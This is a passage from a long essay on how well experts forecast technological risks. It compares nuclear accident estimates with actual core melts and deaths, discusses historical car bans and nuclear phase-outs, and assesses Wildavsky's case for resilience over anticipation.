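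Lewis's group was harder on the executive summary. The summary's table of delayed cancer deaths stopped at an accident with a chance of one in a million, which would cause 170 deaths a year. The main report went on to the one-in-a-billion accident, which would cause 1,500 a year, mostly over a few decades. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary, and its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement that the Commission no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Science Applications, Inc., which defended Rasmussen's results, partly agreed with the criticism. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the average estimate was probably twelve times too high, but also that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of thirteen.

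Ten weeks after the Commission's statement, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and turned down the emergency pumps. About half of the core melted. The containment held back nearly all the radioactivity, and people nearby received an average dose smaller than that from a chest X-ray. Rasmussen's results had given reason to expect this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error.

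A more specific warning had also come out of an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. The same kind of valve stuck open, and operators there also turned down the pumps, but they noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote memos warning that the same combination could uncover a core. Nobody passed the warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island. Like the Convair engineer's memo about the DC-10, this was a missed warning, meaning a correct early warning that nobody acted on in time.

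### Counting the core melts

Two much worse accidents followed. On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine were running a test at low power, where their type of reactor was unstable. The power surged and the reactor exploded. It had no Western-style containment, and a fire carried radioactivity across Europe.

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded backup generators and electrical equipment at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. Because one wave caused these failures together, multiplying their separate probabilities would have understated the risk. Rasmussen's team had concluded that floods and tidal waves were unlikely to affect the overall risk, because designers already had to allow for them. The company that ran Fukushima had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres could reach the site, but it asked for further study instead of building a higher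 wall.

By the end of 2021 the world's power reactors had run for more than 19,000 reactor-years, according to Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* Rasmussen's rate of 1 core melt per 20,000 reactor-years implies about 0.95 core melts in that time. The actual number depends on what one counts.

| What one counts | Reactor-years | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Observed | Observed rate |
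|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents with core damage, Fukushima as one | 19,000 | 0.95 | 10 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Each melted core at the three famous plants | 19,000 | 0.95 | 5 | 1 in 3,800 |
| The three famous accidents | 19,000 | 0.95 | 3 | 1 in 6,300 |
| American water-cooled reactors only | about 4,500 | about 0.2 | 1 | 1 in 4,500 |

The count of ten comes from Visualizing Energy. Lists of this length usually include small or experimental reactors, such as Lucens in Switzerland, which was wrecked in 1969. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, from the campaign group WISE International, quotes a total of 23 core melts, 17 of them due to human error. Leaving out those 17 would make the forecast look better, but it would be unfair because Rasmussen's estimate included human error.

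If Rasmussen's central figure of 1 in 20,000 were the true rate, three or more accidents in 19,000 reactor-years would have a chance of about 7%, and ten would be practically impossible. His upper bound would give 5.7 core melts, which is easily consistent with three or five accidents and less so with ten. His central figure was therefore probably too low for the world as a whole, by a factor of three to ten. But his forecast was for American reactors, and it did reasonably well there, because even if it was exactly right there was a 20% chance of at least one core melt. The older belief in one in a million did far worse, since it implied about 0.02 core melts worldwide.

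After Fukushima, several researchers worked from the accident record instead of fault trees. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, had to use lists from the *Guardian* newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of accidents. They estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, found little or no sign that operators were learning from accidents, and warned that more than one core melt could happen within a decade. No core melt happened in that decade, but this is only weak evidence against their estimate, because at that rate the chance of a decade without one was still about 30%.

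Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, ranked accidents by cost and also concluded that the industry underestimated the danger of another disaster. Their collection of more than 200 accidents was the biggest analysed up to then, according to Hakner (2016) in *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*. Unlike Rose and Sweeting, Wheatley and colleagues found that accidents had become less frequent after Chernobyl. But the most expensive accidents accounted for most of the total cost, so the danger did not necessarily fall in proportion to the number of accidents.

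All such estimates rest on very few disasters. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, gave recent events more weight and found that Fukushima alone raised their estimate of the next year's risk tenfold. The three Fukushima reactors were on the same coast and were hit by the same tsunami, so they may count as one event or three, and the choice greatly affects the estimates. Rose and Sweeting also discuss this problem of independence in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*.

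Engineers often object that these studies pool old designs with new ones. This is a good reason to leave out Chernobyl and the early experimental plants when judging Western reactors, since no Western utility ran a reactor like Chernobyl's. The objection is weaker for Fukushima, because one of the two plants Rasmussen's team studied in detail, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, used the same basic type of reactor and containment. Newer designs have better protection against losing power, and their makers calculate core-melt rates well below one in a million per reactor-year. Those figures may be right, but they come from the same method Rasmussen's team used, and experience cannot confirm them, because that would take more than three million reactor-years without a core melt.

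### Deaths at Chernobyl and Fukushima

Two workers died on the night of the Chernobyl explosion, and 28 more people, mostly plant staff and firefighters, died of radiation sickness within months. Thousands of people who had drunk contaminated milk as children later developed thyroid cancer. Most such cancers are treatable, and the United Nations scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, knew of 15 deaths from them by 2005.

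Estimates of the eventual number of cancer deaths vary enormously, mainly because researchers include different numbers of people:

- The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, estimated in 2005 up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 people with the highest exposures.
- The World Health Organization raised this to about 9,000 by adding five million residents of other contaminated areas.
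- Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006) estimated 16,000 for the whole of Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000.
- Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, in a report for a Green member of the European Parliament, put the worldwide figure at 30,000 to 60,000.

In a book, Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues claim almost a million deaths by 2004, but they attribute general differences in death rates between regions to radiation, and few specialists accept their estimate.

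The larger mainstream estimates depend on the effect of very small doses. Regulators generally assume that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. A dose of one sievert, the unit of radiation harm, adds roughly five percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. A thousandth of that dose would add 0.005 points. If ten million people each received this smaller dose, the assumption implies 500 deaths, too few to detect among the roughly two million people who would die of cancer anyway.

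People who doubt the assumption point out that cells repair damage, and that studies of places with high natural radiation, such as Kerala in India, have not found a clear excess of cancer. But David Richardson and colleagues (2023) followed more than 300,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States and found that cancer deaths rose with dose, at least as steeply at low doses as at high ones. This seems to be stronger evidence, though the workers' doses were still mostly larger than those of most Europeans after Chernobyl. UNSCEAR advises against predicting deaths by multiplying very small doses by very large populations.

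UNSCEAR has found no harm to Fukushima residents' health that it can attribute directly to radiation, and it expects no detectable rise in cancer. Japan's government has accepted one worker's death from lung cancer as work-related. The evacuation was much deadlier. About 160,000 people left their homes, including frail patients moved from hospitals and nursing homes, sometimes without proper care. Officials in Fukushima prefecture have recognised more than 2,300 deaths as indirect results of the disaster. Some of these followed from the earthquake and tsunami, but most seem connected with the evacuation and the years of displacement. In hindsight, many people would have been safer staying, though nobody knew in the first days how much radioactivity would escape.

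These deaths have to be compared with the deaths that other energy sources would have caused, and for much of the period the main alternative was coal. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly from air pollution, compared with about 0.03 for nuclear power. A large coal plant produces around 8 terawatt-hours a year, so at that rate it would kill about 200 people a year without any accident.

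The nuclear figure uses a low estimate of deaths from Chernobyl, but a higher one makes little difference to the comparison. Reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours since the 1960s. With 60,000 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,300 from Fukushima, the rate would be about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, still one-fortieth of coal's. Coal's figure is also uncertain, because it comes from European plants and, like the Chernobyl estimates, multiplies small risks by large populations. Coal plants with modern filters kill fewer people, and wind and solar power are about as safe as nuclear, so the comparison favours nuclear power much more strongly for 1975 than for a country choosing today.

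### Too few accidents and too many deaths?

Judging by the number of core melts, official studies mostly underestimated how often accidents would happen, though Rasmussen was much closer than the experts before him. It is less clear that worst-case studies overestimated the deaths.

The forecasts did exaggerate early deaths. Chernobyl was close to the accident that Brookhaven imagined in 1965, involving a reactor that produced 1,000 megawatts of electricity and had no effective containment. Chernobyl killed about 30 people quickly, compared with the working estimate of 45,000. However, Brookhaven was calculating an upper limit, and Chernobyl could have been worse. The heat of the fire lifted much of the radioactivity high into the air, and the nearest town, Pripyat, escaped the heaviest fallout. The forecasts did not exaggerate delayed deaths in the same way. Rasmussen's worst case of 1,500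 cancer deaths a year would total 45,000 over thirty years, which is within the range of serious estimates for Chernobyl.

Both kinds of study underestimated the cost. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that Fukushima will cost at least $170 billion. In 2016 dollars, the worst cases were about $60 billion in WASH-740, $130 billion in the 1965 update and $60 billion in the Rasmussen report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission thought the largest accident might force people to leave 290 square miles. Japan evacuated more than 400, and the Ukrainian part of the Chernobyl exclusion zone alone covers about 1,000. British planners made a similar mistake before the Second World War, when they prepared for mass deaths from bombing but overlooked homelessness.

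### The link to nuclear weapons

People foresaw a separate danger, the spread of nuclear weapons, before anyone had built a nuclear power station. In March 1946 a committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal reported that work on atomic energy for peaceful purposes and for bombs was largely interchangeable. Plants that enrich uranium for reactors can enrich it further for weapons, and used reactor fuel contains plutonium. The committee wanted an international authority to own the dangerous parts of the industry, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on one.

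In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility that fifteen or twenty countries would have nuclear weapons by 1975, unless efforts to stop their spread succeeded. By 1975 six countries had tested one, and nine have them today. Kennedy's warning was conditional and governments acted on it, so it should not be called a false alarm. Most countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, and some that might have built bombs relied on American protection instead.

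Civilian power stations have contributed less to the spread of nuclear weapons than people feared. The first countries to build the bomb did so in military programmes, mostly before they had much nuclear electricity. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Miller suggests that these programmes attract scrutiny and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions.

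But the civilian label has sometimes provided cover for weapons work. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Iran described its uranium enrichment as civilian, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Accident statistics and deaths per terawatt-hour don't include this risk. A bomb made with civilian technology that destroyed a city could kill more people than Chernobyl did by any mainstream estimate.

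## What happened where cars or nuclear power were refused?

Premise 3 of the argument from precedent is that stopping the earlier technology would have been a mistake. This is hard to test for cars because nearly every country adopted them, though a few small places banned them for years or decades. There is more evidence about nuclear power, because several rich countries closed working reactors or stopped building new ones, and researchers have estimated the resulting harm.

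### Four places that banned cars

The government of Graubünden, a mountainous canton in eastern Switzerland, banned cars from all its roads on 17 August 1900. Its stated reason, which the Swiss Federal Court later quoted in *Urteil vom 1. Oktober 1920* (1920), was that cars had endangered the mail coaches and other traffic, and that more such incidents could lead to real catastrophes. The government thus refused cars because of a foreseeable risk, based on a few early incidents. People also objected to the noise and stench and resented flashy tourists from the lowlands, according to SwissCommunity's *Graubünden's hairpin turn from car-free to four-wheel drive*. According to *Bermuda*, a newspaper article from the 1940s, one local notable had blamed dust, which would ruin the canton's scarce hay because the canton could not afford to tar its roads.

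The politicians soon wanted to relax the ban, but the voters (all of them men) did not. In 1906 the cantonal parliament opened certain roads to cars for a fee of 50 francs, but a popular vote overturned this. In 1910 the parliament opened one stretch of road, from the cantonal border to the capital, Chur. Voters responded in March 1911 with a law that banned cars and motorcycles everywhere and left the government no power to grant permits. During the First World War the federal government overrode this law so that the canton could license vehicles to carry food, fuel and the sick, and 22 vehicles got permits. In March 1920 voters rejected even limited admission of cars, by 14,644 to 6,754.

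Some of the permit holders sued, arguing that no other canton and no civilised country still banned cars completely. The court upheld the ban. It reasoned that cars brought dust, fumes and danger, especially in the mountains, and that it was up to the canton to weigh these against the benefits.

Voters in Graubünden admitted cars in June 1925, by a narrow majority. It was the ninth popular vote on the subject according to Landwehr's *Graubünden* (2024), and the tenth according to Swiss Spectator's *Graubünden Car Free 1900-1925*. Federal postal buses had by then been using some of the mountain roads for five years, so people had seen that motor vehicles could handle them.

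Graubünden's car ban inconvenienced motorists, who had to stop at the border and have horses or oxen pull their cars, as Swissinfo describes. The 1911 newspaper item *Motors* reported that floods had closed the other routes and trapped nearly two hundred cars at the border. According to Swiss Spectator, the ban held back tourism and the economy. The size of the effect is hard to judge, because most visitors came by train and the First World War emptied Alpine hotels in the same period. Graubünden had 136 cars in 1925 and now has about 150,000, for 200,000 people.

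Prince Edward Island, a farming province in eastern Canada, banned cars in 1908 because they raised dust and terrified horses. Anyone caught driving risked a $500 fine or six months in jail, though some people drove anyway. In 1913 the province allowed cars on three days a week, so that people with nervous horses could travel on the other four, and by the end of the decade it allowed them every day. Deborah Stewart, in *The Island Meets the Auto*, asks whether the ban was ludicrous or a natural response to local conditions. The ban made more sense in 1908 than it would have a few years later, because one car could endanger many people when nearly everyone else on the road had a horse.

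Bermuda refused cars more for the sake of tourism than for safety. An Act of 1905 limited motor vehicles to six miles an hour, but owners of horse-drawn carriages and some wealthy American visitors were not satisfied. Woodrow Wilson, the future president, drafted a petition calling cars an affront "to persons of taste and cultivation", according to *Do You Know about getting around in Bermuda*. It got 111 signatures from tourists, and the colony banned cars in 1908. The ban became harder to defend as the population and the number of visitors grew. In December 1921 a bill to allow some motor vehicles passed its first reading by 16 votes to 15, according to *Deciding to Build a Railway*, but it did not become law. Bermuda instead built an expensive railway, which opened in 1931 and closed in 1948.

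Jonathan Bell writes that military bases brought motor traffic to Bermuda during the Second World War, and that the change became permanent after the colony allowed private cars in 1946. The colony kept tight limits on them, including a 1951 law that allows only one car per household (Cayman Compass' *A tale of two territories*). Accidents are still common and mostly involve scooters, according to The Royal Gazette, so limiting cars may have moved people onto another dangerous vehicle.

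Only Mackinac Island, in Michigan, still has its ban on cars. The village council passed it in July 1898, after carriage drivers petitioned because cars were frightening their horses (Mackinac Island Tourism Bureau's *History of Cars on Mackinac Island*). The state park that covers most of the island followed in 1901, after a summer resident's steam car startled horses and caused carriages to crash. The ban has outlasted its original reason because it became good for business. The island has about 600 residents and can receive more than a million visitors a year, according to Go World Travel's *The Michigan Island That Banned Cars in 1898 and Never Looked Back*, and many of them come partly because there are no cars. In 2023 officials ceremonially banned cars again, and Mackinac State Historic Parks called the ban crucial to the island's heritage.

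Nobody seems to have worked out how many lives any of these bans saved. Even if someone had, the cases would be weak evidence about a world without cars, because all four places could learn from places that had them. When Bermuda admitted cars in 1946, it could import models with far better brakes and copy traffic laws that had been tried elsewhere, and the American death rate per mile had fallen by more than half since 1921. If every country had banned cars in 1900, nobody would have made these improvements. The bans are better evidence about the effects of delay. Graubünden went without cars for 25 years and Bermuda for 38, and both then adopted them quickly, with no obvious lasting damage.

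Graubünden is also one of the few places where people who did not yet depend on cars voted repeatedly on whether to allow them. They voted against cars by more than two to one in 1920, then accepted them in 1925. This is some evidence that people want cars even before they depend on them, though by then the rest of Switzerland was already driving.

### Germany's reactors after Fukushima

In early 2011 Germany had 17 reactors, which produced about a quarter of its electricity. After the Fukushima accident that March, the government took eight out of service and decided to close the rest by 2022, though the last three ran until April 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) studies the ten closures up to 2017. The effects of these closures are easier to separate from their causes because Germany was responding to an accident in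 Japan, not to any change in the cost or condition of its own plants.

The three economists had to estimate how much each German power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open:

1. They collected data on electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and production from 2010 to 2017, mostly hour by hour.
2. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each plant's output under given conditions.
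3. They ran the model twice, once with the closures and once with the closed reactors still producing.
4. They converted the difference in each plant's output into fuel costs, pollution and deaths.

Germany's reactor closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of this, higher net imports from neighbouring countries replaced 10.2, and gas replaced 8.3. By these estimates, the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, and the power sector's carbon dioxide emissions were 13% higher than they would have been without the closures. The working paper estimated the total cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from the deaths. The published version (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion.

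German coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, and wind and solar power grew by more than nuclear power shrank. Defenders of the phase-out can cite these figures, but Jarvis and colleagues would reply that the new wind and solar power would have replaced coal if the reactors had kept running. This is right only if Germany would have built it anyway. To test that assumption, they supposed that Germany would have had 30 terawatt-hours less renewable electricity by 2017 without the phase-out. The estimated cost of the phase-out fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion a year.

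The value they put on a life made a bigger difference. Using $3 million per death instead of $7.9 million cut the total to $6.4 billion. The number of deaths is also uncertain. When they used readings from pollution monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions, the cost of the deaths was $4.3 billion instead of $8.7 billion. At $7.9 million per death, $4.3 billion represents about 540 deaths a year. This second calculation probably missed some deaths because it counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a later preprint on all 17 closures, also found avoidable emissions, illness and deaths.

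Closing reactors removes the risk of an accident and the need to store more waste, which the price of nuclear electricity doesn't fully reflect. Jarvis and colleagues valued these benefits at $3 per megawatt-hour, or $0.2 billion a year. Even at $30 per megawatt-hour, the total was only about $2 billion a year.

They also calculated how likely an accident would have to be to justify the phase-out. They assumed that the reactors would otherwise have run about ten years longer and that another Fukushima would cost $750 billion, the top of one range of estimates. With their original estimate of the phase-out's cost, it would break even if the chance of such an accident during those years were about one in three. With the lower published costs, the break-even chance is roughly 10 to 25%. The world has had two accidents as bad as Fukushima in about 19,000 reactor-years, which implies a chance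 of about 2% for 17 reactors running ten more years. An accident in densely populated Germany might cost more than $750 billion, but it would have to cost at least five times as much for the phase-out to break even on these figures.

### Japan's shutdown and deaths from cold

By May 2012 Japan had stopped all its reactors. Two ran again for about a year, and the others stayed off until at least August 2015. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead and raised electricity prices, by as much as 38% in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi asked whether people had died because they could no longer afford to heat their homes properly.

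When Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident, electricity prices rose most in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. One study used these regional differences to estimate how much less electricity people used as prices rose, and whether cold weather became deadlier where prices rose more. It compared the results with the deaths expected in the same weather at the old prices, and attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. This was already slightly more than the 1,232 deaths that an earlier count had linked to the evacuation around Fukushima.

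The estimate depends on the assumption that nothing else made cold weather deadlier in the regions where prices rose most. Those regions differed in other ways, and the government was urging people to save electricity. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found in *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023) that saving electricity after the accident also increased deaths in very hot weather. If both studies are right, much of the harm came from how Japan dealt with the shortage, and help with heating bills or a less insistent campaign to save electricity might have prevented some of it.

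### Estimates for the whole world

The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels, almost entirely coal, would otherwise have generated the same electricity, and multiplied that output by published death rates for each fuel. The result depends mostly on the assumption of coal. The death rate they used for gas was about a tenth of the rate for coal, so assuming gas instead would have given an estimate of fewer than 200,000 deaths. Coal was the realistic alternative in many countries for much of that period, but some countries would have used more gas or oil, and some would have used less electricity.

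*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found that the growth in the number of nuclear plants slowed sharply after Chernobyl, mainly in democracies. It also examined the influence of competing industries. In the United States, fossil-fuel companies gave more to congressional campaigns after the accident, and their donations became associated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, though they did not speak more about other safety issues.

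They then estimated that the slowdown had caused the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution. According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, they concluded that the world would have had 389 more plants if the earlier building trend had continued, and that each would have saved more than 800,000 years of life.

That figure looks much too high. A plant with two large reactors that produced 16 terawatt-hours a year for all 38 years and replaced only coal would have generated about 600 terawatt-hours. At 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, it would have prevented about 15,000 deaths. If each victim lost ten years of life, that makes 150,000 years, less than a fifth of the estimate. Makarin and colleagues write that the total should not be taken literally, and they could not put a value on the accidents that fewer reactors may have avoided. They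 did find that the slowdown may have made nuclear power more dangerous in one way, because countries kept old reactors running past their planned retirement and such reactors had more incidents.

The assumption that the building trend would have continued is even more doubtful. Construction starts worldwide peaked in 1976, ten years before Chernobyl. American utilities ordered their last reactors of that era in 1978 and cancelled dozens of earlier orders. Reactors take years to build, so many plants failed to open around 1990 because nobody had ordered them in the late 1970s. Yet the United States accounts for 141 million of the 318 million lost years.

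### Costs and opposition

Many people in the energy business think reactors simply became too expensive. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats the accident as only one of the things that held the industry back. Two reactors in Georgia were supposed to cost $14 billion but had cost more than $30 billion when the second opened in 2024. In 2017 two South Carolina utilities abandoned a similar pair of half-built reactors. A gas plant takes about two years to build, so investors face much less risk. If utilities would have stopped ordering reactors for these reasons alone, the resulting deaths can't be attributed to refusing nuclear power out of fear.

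But opposition can also make reactors expensive. Regulators have changed requirements during construction, and protesters have delayed projects in court. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that American states with more environmentalist politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. This suggests that general building costs do not fully explain the difference. However, the energy researcher Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that costs had also risen in France, where the state strongly backed nuclear power and protesters had little effect. Later French data showed a smaller rise.

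Some of the extra cost also paid for safety, such as the changes regulators required after Three Mile Island. A fair estimate of what the world lost therefore cannot be based on hundreds more reactors with both 1970 prices and the 2020 accident rate.

### Which countries changed their minds?

Austria refused nuclear power most completely. In November 1978, 50.5% of voters rejected opening its finished plant at Zwentendorf, and the country has never generated nuclear power. Refusing was easier for Austria than it would have been for Germany because Austria gets most of its electricity from hydropower. Even so, a coal plant was built nearby to replace some of the lost power.

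Germany has kept its phase-out too. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called it a serious strategic mistake in January 2026, but the owners have been dismantling the reactors. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. Most voters in a referendum that August supported restarting it, but there were too few votes for the result to count, and the government has since been studying a restart. Spain plans to close its seven reactors between 2027 and 2035, though in 2025 the owners of the first plant due to close asked to run it until 2030.

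Other countries have moved back toward nuclear power. Sweden, which decided in 1980 to give it up, allowed new reactors again in 2010. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. That August, the Swiss government proposed lifting the ban voters had approved in 2017 on new nuclear plants. Italy has had no reactors since 1990, but its government has drafted a law to bring them back. In January 2026, Japan restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant.

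These reversals don't prove that the original refusals were wrong, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made gas expensive and unreliable, which few people had expected. Some refusals are also easier to undo than others. Japan had kept many of its reactors in a condition to restart, so it could reverse its decision at a moderate cost, whereas Germany would have to rebuild.

### Who pays?

How much people lost by refusing a technology depended heavily on what they used instead. Germany lost a lot, at least in the first years, because it used coal. But studies that start in 2011 may miss a benefit of German anti-nuclear politics. The coalition that negotiated the first phase-out in 2000 also passed the subsidies that later helped to make solar panels cheap everywhere. If German voters would not have supported the subsidies without the phase-out, then refusing nuclear power helped to make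 solar power cheap.

The people who decide to refuse a technology often do not bear most of the drawbacks. In Bermuda, 111 tourists asked for a ban that residents then lived with for 38 years. In Germany, the nuclear closures raised wholesale electricity prices by about 4%, and people downwind of coal plants, some of them probably in neighbouring countries, breathed dirtier air. Owners of hard-coal plants made operating profits 64% higher than they would have without the closures, according to Jarvis and colleagues. Graubünden is closer to an exception, since its voters gave up cars on their own roads, but half of the adults there could not vote.

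Even so, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people notice nuclear accidents more than air pollution because nobody can trace an individual death to a particular chimney. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) similarly notes that road accidents kill more than 3,000 people a year in France, but plane and train crashes provoke more emotion.

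This explanation may be unfair to the public. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), after Chernobyl and Fukushima people came to associate nuclear power with corruption, secrecy and decisions made by too few people. Someone who distrusts the operators has reason to doubt their accident estimates too, and better statistics on air pollution would not remove that reason.

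## When does dealing with risks as they arise work?

On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Aaron Wildavsky wrote to *American Scientist* to defend his article "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". In the letter, *Trial Without Error* (1979), he argued that people learn only by making mistakes, as scientists do when they reject theories and voters do when they throw governments out. He thought opponents of nuclear power were demanding "trial without error", meaning that nobody may try anything until they can guarantee that it will do no harm. He wrote that no new activity could meet that standard, and that the steam engine would have failed it too.

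Wildavsky said that he was not advocating nuclear power and would apply the same rule to solar energy. He would even have limited nuclear power if it had looked likely to dominate the energy supply, because a country with several sources can cope when one of them fails. If reactors turned out to be more dangerous than other plants at a similar cost, he expected them to lose out to competition. This is doubtful, because competition drives out a dangerous technology only if buyers pay for the harm it causes, and people who bought electricity from coal plants did not pay for the deaths from the smoke.

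Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), developed the letter into a general theory with two strategies. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before any damage is done. Resilience is the capacity to absorb unexpected harm, learn from it and recover. He usually preferred resilience. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, picks out the three ideas behind this preference:

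- Nobody can be certain what a new technology will do.
- The same things often cause both safety and harm. Chlorine makes drinking water safe from disease, for example, but also forms a weak carcinogen in it.
- A system stays safe as a whole only if its parts take risks, as when some firms fail and others learn from them.

Wildavsky accepted anticipation for some dangers. In *Aaron Wildavsky*, an undated radio interview with Michael Phillips, he said that people should prevent a danger when they know what will happen, how and when, and what to do about it without making things worse. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, similarly say that people must know the kind of harm, its probability and an effective remedy. According to Short, Wildavsky leaned towards resilience if people could predict a danger but didn't know what to do about it, or the reverse. He thought people could rarely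 meet the conditions for anticipation. He told Phillips that he had looked for any important development in his lifetime that somebody had predicted, and had found none.

### Use reveals hazards that studies miss

The main argument for resilience is that some dangers come to light only when many people use a technology. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of Wildavsky's book, describes many people trying unknown things on a small scale. Some of them are harmed, and everyone else learns from it. The Comet airliner is a good example, since de Havilland had tested the cabin for metal fatigue but the results had misled its engineers.

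The philosopher Karl Popper had made a similar argument about politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He recommended piecemeal reform, in which a government changes one institution at a time, compares the result with what it expected, and corrects its mistakes. He opposed remaking a whole society at once, partly because nobody could tell which change had caused which result. His argument supports trials only if they are small enough for people to learn from. The first few thousand cars were such a trial. By the time most families owned a car, cars had changed streets, suburbs, shopping and the air all at once, and the effects of these changes were much harder to separate.

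Other writers have turned the case for trial and error into rules about the burden of proof. Thierer (2014) argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. His main example is the internet, which was closed to commercial use until 1989. He writes that the people who kept businesses out probably meant well but could not imagine what they were preventing.

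The philosopher Max More wrote a similar rule after a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, a group that hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. More's *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a technology. It allows restrictions only against harms that are both fairly probable and severe, and it discounts harms that people could adapt to. More also argued from precedent, claiming that wide use of the precautionary principle would have meant no electricity, no X-rays and no travel beyond walking distance.

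In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, identified the main difficulty with learning from use, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can easily change it but do not know what needs changing. By the time they know, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended favoring technologies that are cheap and quick to alter, so that mistakes do less damage.

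More seems to have noticed the problem. In his 2005 text, he advised decision-makers to review a decision once conditions might have changed significantly. In the 2008 version, he added that the review should come soon enough for correction to be effective and affordable. This is good advice but hard to follow, because nobody can know in advance when correction will stop being affordable.

The dilemma is less severe in practice than Collingridge's wording suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that compares several decades of cases, finds that regulators did well when a technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. If engineers know what a new engine burns, they can work out much of what its exhaust will contain. Regulators had far more trouble when scientists discovered a new kind of harm from something already in wide use, as happened with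 smog. Even in the easier cases, people put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to reduce their emissions. The article counts this as a success only if the environment can recover in the meantime.

### Does wealth make people safer?

Wildavsky also argued that "richer is safer", because knowledge, money and capable organisations help a society deal with dangers that nobody predicted. He gave the example of AIDS: nobody could have prepared a remedy in advance, but the United States had a biotechnology industry that could work on one. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite a calculation by the legal scholar Peter Huber that a 15% rise in income does as much for the safety of a 45-year-old factory worker as removing every hazard from his workplace. If that is right, an expensive precaution can kill more people than it saves. The deaths from cold that followed Japan's higher electricity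 prices are evidence for this.

Huber's comparison is harder to interpret, because good health also helps people earn money. Rich countries spend more on science and public health too. Short points out that governments did much of this work and were often trying to anticipate dangers, so it is odd to credit the results entirely to trial and error.

Wildavsky went further and argued that because society keeps getting safer despite new hazards, new things must bring more safety than danger. This is true at most of new things taken together. American life expectancy rose by more than 13 years between 1925 and 1975, while cars spread lead dust through every American city. Better medicine and cleaner water more than made up for the harm, but they didn't depend on leaded petrol.

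Short also objects that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms without asking who got which. A pedestrian killed in Cincinnati in 1923, for example, did not benefit from the safer cars that came later.

### Unsafe designs lead to safer ones

In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky wrote that people cannot learn from the first generation of a technology to improve the second if there is no first generation. A rule that forbids trials therefore prevents people from discovering safer designs. Both the jets that followed the Comet and the cars that Bermuda imported in 1946 support his argument.

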